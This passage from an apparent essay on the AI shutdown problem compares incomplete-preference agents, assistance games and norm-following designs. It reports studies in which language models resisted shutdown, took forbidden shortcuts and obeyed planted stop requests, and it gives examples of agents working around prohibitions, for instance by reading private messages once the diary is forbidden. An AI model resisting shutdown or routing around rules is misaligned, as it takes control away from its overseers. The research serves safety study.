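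Her argument applies most obviously to Thornley's agents, which have preferences with deliberate gaps that pressure toward coherence could close. She says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, which could describe an instruction-follower, although its makers' preferences would put some pressure on it to become coherent.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, by John Wentworth, explains how this might happen. An assistant might expect a 40 per cent chance of staying on and clearing half the hall, a 10 per cent chance of staying on and clearing all of it, and a 50 per cent chance of shutting down. It prefers a clear hall to a half-clear one but has no preference between either and shutdown. It could commit to two swaps. In half of the cases where the hall would end up half-clear, it causes its own shutdown. In an equal number of cases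 where it would have shut down, it prevents this and clears the whole hall. The chances are now 20, 30 and 50 per cent, so the assistant shuts down as often as before, but its owner no longer decides when.

Thornley replies that this process can only fill gaps in the agent's preferences, not reverse preferences it already has. Under his rule, resisting shutdown is hardly ever in a gap, because it nearly always leaves the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. This answers the simple case of guarding a switch. It is less clear that it answers the swap, which raises the share of runs that end with a clear hall from 20 to 60 per cent when the assistant stays on. Wentworth said he was reasonably optimistic that the problem could be overcome, but not just by choosing a different decision rule.

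### Whether agents need to be built for shutdown

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that designs like Thornley's can make agents easier to stop but argues that they sacrifice too much to do so. His example comes from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, in which Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train simple agents to collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button lengthens the run. The training rewards agents for varying the length of their runs, and the researchers score the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), where Pr(l) is the probability that the run has length l, so it is highest when every length is equally likely. Usefulness is the share of the coins available in a run of a given length that the agent collects, averaged over the lengths.

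Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers ten. An ordinary agent presses the button to get the long run and collects ten. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5, yet it scores a perfect 1 for usefulness because it takes every coin available in whichever run it gets. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who won't pay taxes because he would be richer for not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail. Both ignore how their choices affect which situation they end up in. The long run could offer any number of coins, so the loss has no upper limit. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

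If running out of battery counts as shutting down, a neutral household assistant won't go to its charger, and someone else will have to plug it in. That seems tolerable in a house, but it would be a much bigger problem for an agent working alone for months.

Thorstad also doubts that it is as hard as the shutdown literature suggests to build a competent agent that will shut down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. Likewise, an agent should take people's urgent requests to stop as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous, and if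 it cares at all about what they want, it has a further reason to comply.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns situations unlike any in training. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, whatever rewards that function assigns in other situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, arguing that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one.

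The boxes example supports part of Thorstad's argument. Suppose the assistant knows that throwing them out could do 1,000 units of harm instead of 10. At p = 0.91, finishing the job is then worth about −77, so even the assistance-game agent stops when its owner says so. The agent gives a request the most weight when it can see that the stakes are high. But Thorstad relies here on the same mechanism as the off-switch game, and he cites the assistance-game papers for it. An agent whose model leaves out the catastrophe, like Carey's assistant with the sign error, will treat the urgent request as a slip. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects agents to be that badly confused about human preferences should defend the assumption. That is a fair demand, but it doesn't settle who should bear the risk until someone provides that defense.

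### What language models do when told to stop

Language-model agents offer some evidence about whether an agent without an explicit utility function will defer. Such an agent reads its instructions and the record of its work so far, then produces the next message or command. It has no hand-written function for scoring outcomes, though training may have given it habits that work like goals.

As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent only when the researchers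 told it that shutdown had priority over literally everything else.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the reply from Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter standard that counts anything but immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. When told in advance that it might have to shut down and should allow it, it complied in 84 per cent. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths problems and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even after being told that a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time when the order came after it had finished the problems. The researchers conclude that the model was unsure which of two instructions mattered more, and that the test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They don't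 claim that their wording would work elsewhere.

One reader objected that clear instructions may only have outweighed the model's reasons for resisting. On this view, the model still reasoned that shutdown would prevent it from finishing, which is how an instrumental subgoal arises, but it gave more weight to following instructions. Both sides agree that the unfinished task explains much of the behaviour, which is enough to show that leaving out the utility function doesn't guarantee deference. The coffee robot's reasoning needs only a task, and these models had one. They also didn't behave like Shah's instruction-follower, which wouldn't need to be told that "shut down" overrides "solve these problems".

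In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) later tried to remove the ambiguity by giving ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a useful shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or interfering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. The rules allowed the shortcut in a quarter of all runs. Blocking the approved procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while stressing the task's importance had no comparable effect. The models were most likely to break a rule when they couldn't finish the task otherwise, as one would expect if the task works like a goal.

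The closest match to the "stop" case comes from October 2026. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recorded programming work, at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, and put them to seven current models in 63,000 trials. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. They failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' work. The researchers also ran tests without the signature system, and others in which the request was hidden in a file or other data that the model read during its task, where obeying is the mistake. These are the results for the set with the highest rate:

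| Model | Didn't stop, with signature system | Didn't stop, without it | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

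The last column illustrates Dai's third point on a small scale. Without the signature system, Gemini was among the models most likely to stop for its operator, and it was also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Qwen never obeyed a planted request, but it ignored nearly half of the plain ones. Most models did far better with the system, though we can't attribute the improvement to the signature alone, because the same instructions also named the trusted operator and explained how to respond.

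Some models checked the signature, found it genuine and still carried on. On the developers' recordings, about 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after a successful check. Biyani and colleagues sorted the reasons that models gave for not stopping. In 12 to 26 per cent of failures, depending on the set, the model put the task first, and in others it said that the work was nearly done. When Kimi received a warning that it had almost used up its budget and should stop immediately, it took this as a reason to hurry. An agent that follows instructions is prone to this misreading. The models were most willing to stop when told that the task had been cancelled, which would have left them nothing to finish.

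These rates are low, and they come from newer models than Schlatter's, but the test covers only part of corrigibility. A model that talked its operator out of ever asking it to stop would get a perfect score. The models had only the goals in their instructions, so the results don't show what a model with a hidden goal of its own would do. The reasons the models stated also may not be their real ones.

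Thornley is a co-author of both *ShutdownMod* and the coin experiments, which include an attempt to train his kind of neutrality into language models. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a test, unlike anything in the training, in which two models could pay to influence when they would shut down. Training reduced the average probability that they would pay from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training, and on about 1 per cent or fewer afterwards. A fully neutral agent would never pay, so the models learned the preference only in part.

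## Why advocates of norm-following AI find reward uncertainty insufficient

A norm is a rule that a group shares and enforces, such as the rule against reading someone else's diary. Some researchers want AI systems to infer such rules from how people behave and follow them, without trying to maximise anyone's values. Shah has argued for this, and so has Hadfield-Menell, who helped invent the assistance game. Neither rejects reward uncertainty, but both think it isn't enough to make a machine safe.

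### An off switch for when the reward model is wrong

Shah would accept a well-specified agent that overrides people, but his main concern is that shutdown should work even when the agent's reward model is wrong. An agent whose only reason to obey the switch comes from that model can lose that reason when the model is wrong, as Carey's assistant with the sign error did. Shah concludes that reward uncertainty is not enough to make a machine accept shutdown.

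Norm-following helps only if the machine can still apply the norm correctly when its reward model is wrong. An assistant that has learned the rule "stop when your owner tells you to" doesn't need to estimate its owner's reward before it stops. Suppose the reward model is badly wrong in 10 per cent of homes and the assistant misapplies the rule in 5 per cent. If the two errors are independent, both happen in only 0.5 per cent of homes. But if designers train one network on the same data for both purposes, whatever corrupts the reward model may also corrupt the rule, and both errors could happen in as many as 5 per cent of homes. The protection therefore depends on keeping the rule separate from the reward estimate, which a norm-following design does not guarantee.

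The rule has the advantage that learning strengthens it, as with Christiano's act-based agent. An assistant that watches how people treat an order to stop should become more certain that the rule applies.

### Learning what not to do

In 2019, Shah proposed dividing the problem of learning human values into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He expects ordinary AI research to keep making progress on what to do. He thinks safety work should concentrate on what not to do, because catastrophe happens when a system doesn't know this. On this view, an AI system doesn't have to get human values right as long as it avoids mistakes so bad that people can no longer learn from them and build something better. People would stay in charge and use AI as a tool. If they later wanted a machine to pursue their values unsupervised, they could first take the time to work out what those values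 are.

Norms differ from values in three ways, and a designer could in principle copy any one of these features without the others. First, most norms are prohibitions, though some require action, such as helping an injured person. Second, norms leave many acts permitted. A reward function ranks every plan, so an agent that maximises it always has a reason to look for a better one, whereas "don't litter" rules out some plans and leaves the rest unranked. Third, norms belong to groups. A driver may not care which side of the road she uses as long as everyone uses the same one. A robot could infer from her wish to avoid a crash that drivers should agree on a side, but it has to look at the other drivers to find out which. Shah thinks prohibition and permissiveness are closely linked, and he is most hopeful about research that tackles all three features together.

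He also thinks norms are easier to learn than values. People disagree about what human values are, but children learn not to litter or take other people's things. Researchers can also check a machine's guesses against norms that everyone knows. He doesn't claim that norm-following is easier than building a corrigible agent by some other method.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) shows how this kind of learning could work. Its simulated agents assume that most others pursue their own desires while complying with one shared set of norms. A newcomer can then infer the norms from others' compliance and violations, and a group whose members start with different beliefs can settle on the same norms.

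In an example with invented numbers, a household assistant starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the house has a rule against wearing shoes indoors. With such a rule, 95 per cent of visitors would take off their shoes, and without one, half would. After five visitors in a row take off their shoes, the assistant's estimate rises to 73 per cent. But if only one hurried visitor in ten would take off their shoes without a rule, seeing just one hurried visitor do so raises the estimate from 10 to 51 per cent, because compliance is the strongest evidence of a norm when it goes against what the person would otherwise want to do.

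Like an assistance-game agent, the assistant here uses Bayes' rule and cannot learn a norm that its designers left out of the possibilities it considers. Shah's case for tractability therefore depends on norms being simpler than values and easier to check.

### The vase and the unwritten contract

In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, compared a reward function to an employment contract. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen, so law and custom supply the missing terms. In their example, designers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room. A vase stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A worker hired to carry the same boxes would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention it either, but she knows how her employer and, if necessary, a court would react.

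Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that aligning AI with human values will require machines that can predict how a community would judge an act. They consider writing the community's norms into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. Shah instead claims that following norms may be enough to avoid catastrophe, even if the machine never learns human values.

A defender of assistance games can reply that the agent in such a game never treats an instruction as complete. It takes "clear the hall" as one piece of evidence about what its owner wants, and it can find other evidence in the room. Shah's own research used a form of inverse reinforcement learning to do this. Suppose people have carried things past the vase 100 times and it is still intact. If nobody cared about it and each trip had a 3 per cent chance of breaking it, its chance of surviving all 100 trips would be about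 5 per cent. If people were taking care and each trip had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking it, its chance of surviving would be about 90 per cent. An assistant that began by thinking these two explanations equally likely should now be about 95 per cent sure that people want the vase intact, although nobody has mentioned it.

This is a good reply as long as the vase belongs to the assistant's owner. Suppose it belongs to a neighbour instead, and the owner has always thought it ugly. The assistant might correctly learn that its owner steps around the vase only to avoid a quarrel. If the neighbour goes away for a month and could never find out who broke it, an assistant that serves only its owner has little reason to avoid the vase, even though the norm against breaking other people's things still applies. The argument from incomplete contracts is therefore stronger against serving one person's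 reward than against being uncertain about it.

### Doubt about whether there is a utility function

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) raises the more fundamental objection that an assistance-game agent can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about "whether the human has a utility function at all".

The way expected reward is calculated supports his argument. Suppose the designers assign a probability of 0.3 to the human having no reward function. To calculate a plan's expected reward, the agent needs a number for the plan's reward in that case, and there isn't one. If the designers enter 0 for every plan, they have given her a reward function after all, one under which she is indifferent between all plans.

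Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. In the household example, the boxes might hold letters from the owner's late father but block the hall for her mother's wheelchair. An assistance-game agent would assume that the owner puts some weight w on her mother's access and 1 − w on the letters. It would treat her hesitation as noise around the true w, but if Berlin is right, there is no true w.

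The objection depends on Berlin's claim, which Spizzirri treats as more settled than it is. Even if some values have no common measure, people make many ordinary trade-offs. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that people buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to put cost, quality and time on one scale. They think a learned reward function can be adequate for a system limited to such tasks.

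For harder choices, designers could give the agent a set of utility functions and let it act alone only when they all favour the same plan. Spizzirri answers that when the functions disagree, the system must still weigh the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. He objects that asking about every decision doesn't scale. That is a serious problem for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour. For the letters, though, the owner would want to be asked.

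Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that keeping an agent uncertain about its utility function may avoid dangerous incentives. They object to using preferences as the target, not to the claim that reward uncertainty produces deference. They argue that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms, and that preferences change as these do. An assistant that serves someone for years therefore has no single set of preferences to match.

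Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow the standards of their social role. A general-purpose assistant should therefore behave as a good assistant would. A good assistant is uncertain about what a person wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is better. It respects the person's values, including when they change, and it may refuse to harm others on her behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the original CIRL paper for the uncertainty about what a person wants, so they keep reward uncertainty as one part of the assistant's role.

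Norms also offer a way to handle conflicts between people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi covers people and machines that all maximise expected utility. If the machine must prefer any option that everyone prefers, its utility function has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the boxes belong to the neighbour, who would lose 12 if the assistant threw them out, and the assistant's owner would gain 10 from the space. With equal weights, the assistant leaves the boxes alone. With a weight of 0.6 on its owner and 0.4 on the neighbour, throwing them out is worth 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, so the assistant throws them out. An assistant that follows the rule against disposing of other people's property leaves the boxes alone without needing any weights, and two people can agree on that rule without agreeing on how much each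 of them counts.

### Norms as something a community keeps making

A fixed list of norms would not satisfy Spizzirri either, because he argues that any specification becomes a trap once the process it governs can no longer revise it. This applies to written principles as much as to reward functions, since "be helpful and harmless" names two aims that can conflict and gives no way to choose between them. Retraining a system on newer data only replaces one fixed target with another. An assistance-game agent does keep learning, but only within the set of reward functions its designers chose. Spizzirri wants systems that can revise the concepts they use to understand values, though he admits that nobody knows whether this is achievable.

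*Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) gives a more concrete account of what such a system would have to follow. Hadfield thinks people jointly judge which acts are acceptable, through institutions ranging from courts to an argument about who left the milk out in the office kitchen, so it is a mistake to look for values in individual heads or in documents. These institutions have to be stable enough for people to plan around and flexible enough to deal with new situations. For this reason, she criticizes training a model on a written constitution. A phrase like "due process" has a definite meaning only because courts keep deciding what it covers.

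Hadfield wants AI to have what she calls normative competence, the general ability to enter an unfamiliar group and work out what it accepts. Her example is a request for pictures of German soldiers in 1943. A model trained with a general rule against drawing only white men can get this badly wrong, whereas a human illustrator would know what was appropriate or ask what the pictures were for. She also argues that a newcomer should pay attention to what people punish, because punishment keeps a norm in force.

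If Hadfield is right, an assistance-game agent can't learn everything it needs to know by observing one person, because some of the relevant judgements depend on the group and may change over time. Designers could make the owner's reward depend on the norms of the owner's community, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note. But the agent would still need a model of that community, and Hadfield thinks the field has neglected building such models.

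### A test with arbitrary rules

People's skill at picking up norms shows that the task is possible, but language models may not share that skill. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hadfield's group that tested this. A small newcomer model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two GPT-5-nano models working on difficult multiple-choice questions. Exchanging reasoning and then revising answers made the newcomer more accurate, but the other two models shared their reasoning with it only if its message followed a norm that nobody had told it. Otherwise they replied "No response."

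The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Because the norms were new, a model could not have learned them in training. The newcomer could watch the members talk to each other in some rounds and take part in others.

A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, even when a much stronger model powered it, and its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent. The researchers then added a module that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm. They tried four versions:

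- One rewrote the message in the style of the members' messages.
- One wrote down the rule it had inferred and then applied it.
- One estimated what each member believed the norm to be.
- One compared messages that the members had accepted with messages they had refused.

The modules helped considerably, but how much depended on the type of norm and on the model running the module.

In another test, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. The newcomers copied these habits too, and those that followed the norm best tended to copy them the most. In one case the real norm was to include a certain symbol, but the module's inferred norm also required every message to have a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

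The researchers then made copying a disadvantage by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving members long-winded habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. A newcomer that could identify which behaviour mattered would have dropped the sonnet. Instead, both accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all the modules and models. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both fell by more than half. Children also copy pointless actions, but earlier studies found that they do so less when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

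Wynn and colleagues conclude that these models imitate behaviour without inferring which parts of it are normative. The evidence from the module that rewrites messages in the members' style is weak, because the researchers asked it to copy. The two modules designed to attend to refusals or to the members' beliefs provide stronger evidence. They copied less, but they still copied habits that they could have ruled out as norms by noticing that another member got answers without them.

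The norms in this experiment concern wording, and most require the newcomer to do something. Shah's argument is about prohibitions against serious harm, many of which already appear in a language model's training data. A model that copied too many prohibitions might be overcautious rather than dangerous. Still, the results are evidence against relying on current models to learn an unfamiliar community's norms by watching it.

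### The nearest strategy that no rule forbids

Shah warns that even if designers give a goal-directed agent a perfect list of prohibitions, an intelligent enough agent will probably find the nearest unblocked strategy. This is a plan that gets almost the same result as a forbidden one without breaking any of the rules.

In the example of the boxes in the hall, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 5 to the assistant before it has any clues. Reading her diary first is worth 6, because the assistant would then know for certain whether she wants the space. If the designers forbid that, the assistant might read her private messages, which reveal nearly as much and are worth 5.9. If they forbid that too, it might question her sister under a pretext. Each rule only slightly reduces the value the assistant can expect, and it still has the same reason to look for a way around the next one.

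People also wrote their norms for other people, so the norms rely partly on human limits to prevent harm. For example, anyone may write to their political representative, and this does no harm because few people write more than a handful of letters, but an AI system could send a million without breaking the rule.

Shah thinks that an agent is very likely to find such strategies if its norms never change. He is less pessimistic if they change as fast as the world does, though he said in 2019 that it was too early to tell. A human cleaner who knows not to read the diary doesn't read the messages instead, because she understands that the rule protects privacy. A machine could do the same if it inferred the purpose of each norm, but working out why people have a norm is close to working out what they value, so this approach loses some of the simplicity that made norms attractive.

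The problem doesn't arise for a system that isn't searching for the best way to reach a goal. But Shah concedes that norm-following isn't obviously an optimisation problem, which makes it hard to fit into current methods of training AI. The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent breaks a norm. If reading the diary gives the assistant a reward of 1, a penalty of 2 is enough to stop it. But if the stakes are ten times higher, the reward of 10 outweighs the penalty and the assistant reads the diary. An infinite penalty doesn't solve this, because nearly every plan has some tiny chance of breaking a norm. Every such plan would have an expected value of minus infinity, so the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

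*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) argues that reward training in general reduces norms to penalties for violating them, and that these penalties influence a system only when someone might notice a violation.

Giving an agent a separate reward function for each role doesn't work either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that an agent that adds up its rewards across roles gains by spending more time in the roles that give the most reward. An assistant that gets more reward for cooking than for bookkeeping would have a reason to steer its owner away from bookkeeping. They suggest extending Thornley's design so that the agent has no preference between different schedules of roles, but say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

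### Norms that are unjust, out of date or in conflict

A system that learns norms from what people enforce will also learn the bad ones. In a household where the husband controls the money and relatives criticise any wife who asks about it, the assistant would learn not to show her the accounts. An assistance-game agent serving the wife would show her, while one serving the husband might not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many norms are oppressive. They would align AI with standards that everyone affected could accept on fair terms, even where people haven't actually reached an agreement. This is a better target, but a machine can't learn it from what a community punishes. The machine or its designers would have to judge what a fair agreement would contain.

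A norm can also stop serving its purpose as circumstances change. Spizzirri describes an assistant that always asks for consent, as the norm requires. The assistant encourages its users to trust it because trusting users are easier to help, and over time they trust it so much that they agree to things they would once have refused. It has obtained explicit approval every time, but the norm was meant to protect a freedom to refuse that the users may no longer really have. An assistance-game agent could have a similar problem if it treated each "yes" as honest evidence about reward.

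Communities often have an institution, such as a court, to settle conflicts between norms. But a machine that detects gas in a neighbour's locked flat can't wait for a ruling. It has to decide whether the duty to prevent harm overrides the rule against entering other people's homes. Most communities have an answer for that case, but not for many of the conflicts that new technology will create.

### One case without a norm and one with a clear norm

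The two approaches differ most when norms give no guidance and when they forbid something that seems to be for the best.

For a case where people have no settled norm, suppose the neighbour also has a household assistant, which offers to exchange predictions of when each household will be out so that both machines can do their noisy work without disturbing anyone. The exchange would be worth 2 to the owner if she didn't mind it and −8 if she did, and her assistant thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she would mind. Accepting the offer is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. Asking her first is worth 1.7 if she answers truthfully, after subtracting 0.1 for asking.

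In the case with a clear norm, the assistant could read the diary to find out about the boxes, for a gain of 1 over waiting. It assigns a 10 per cent chance to her minding, in which case the harm to her would be 5, so the expected harm is 0.5.

| Design | Exchanging predictions | Reading the diary |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance-game agent | Asks its owner | Reads it |
| Assistance-game agent that treats norms as evidence about reward | Asks its owner | Leaves it alone at these stakes |
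| Norm-follower that may do whatever no norm forbids | Accepts without asking | Leaves it alone |
| Norm-follower that asks when the norms are unclear | Asks, if it knows whose answer counts | Leaves it alone |

The assistance-game agent does well when there is no norm, because its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask and its model specifies whom to ask. It has no comparable reason to ask the neighbour, whose movements it would also learn about. A norm-follower would have to decide whether the owner, both households or some wider group should settle the question.

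In the diary case, the second design learns that nearly everyone treats diaries as private. If this raises the chance that the diary's owner would mind to 80 per cent, the expected harm is 4, which outweighs the gain of 1, and the agent leaves the diary alone. This supports the reply that an assistance-game agent can take norms into account. But the norm affects the agent's decision only through its estimate of how much the owner would mind. If ten times as much were at stake over the boxes, the gain from reading the diary would be 10, and the agent would read it.

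Reading the owner's diary would sometimes be right. If she were unconscious and the diary listed her drug allergies, most people would want the assistant to read it. A strict norm-follower wouldn't do so unless it had also learned an exception for emergencies.

The case for keeping to the norm depends on how often the agent's reasons for breaking it are mistaken. Suppose breaking a norm is best on one occasion in a thousand, and the agent always recognises those occasions. On the others, its reward model wrongly favours breaking the norm one time in a hundred. When the model favours breaking the norm, it is right only about 9 per cent of the time. An assistance-game agent could make this calculation itself if its designers had given it a realistic error rate for its own reward model. Without that error rate, it takes the model's estimate at face value and breaks the norm whenever the model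 favours doing so.
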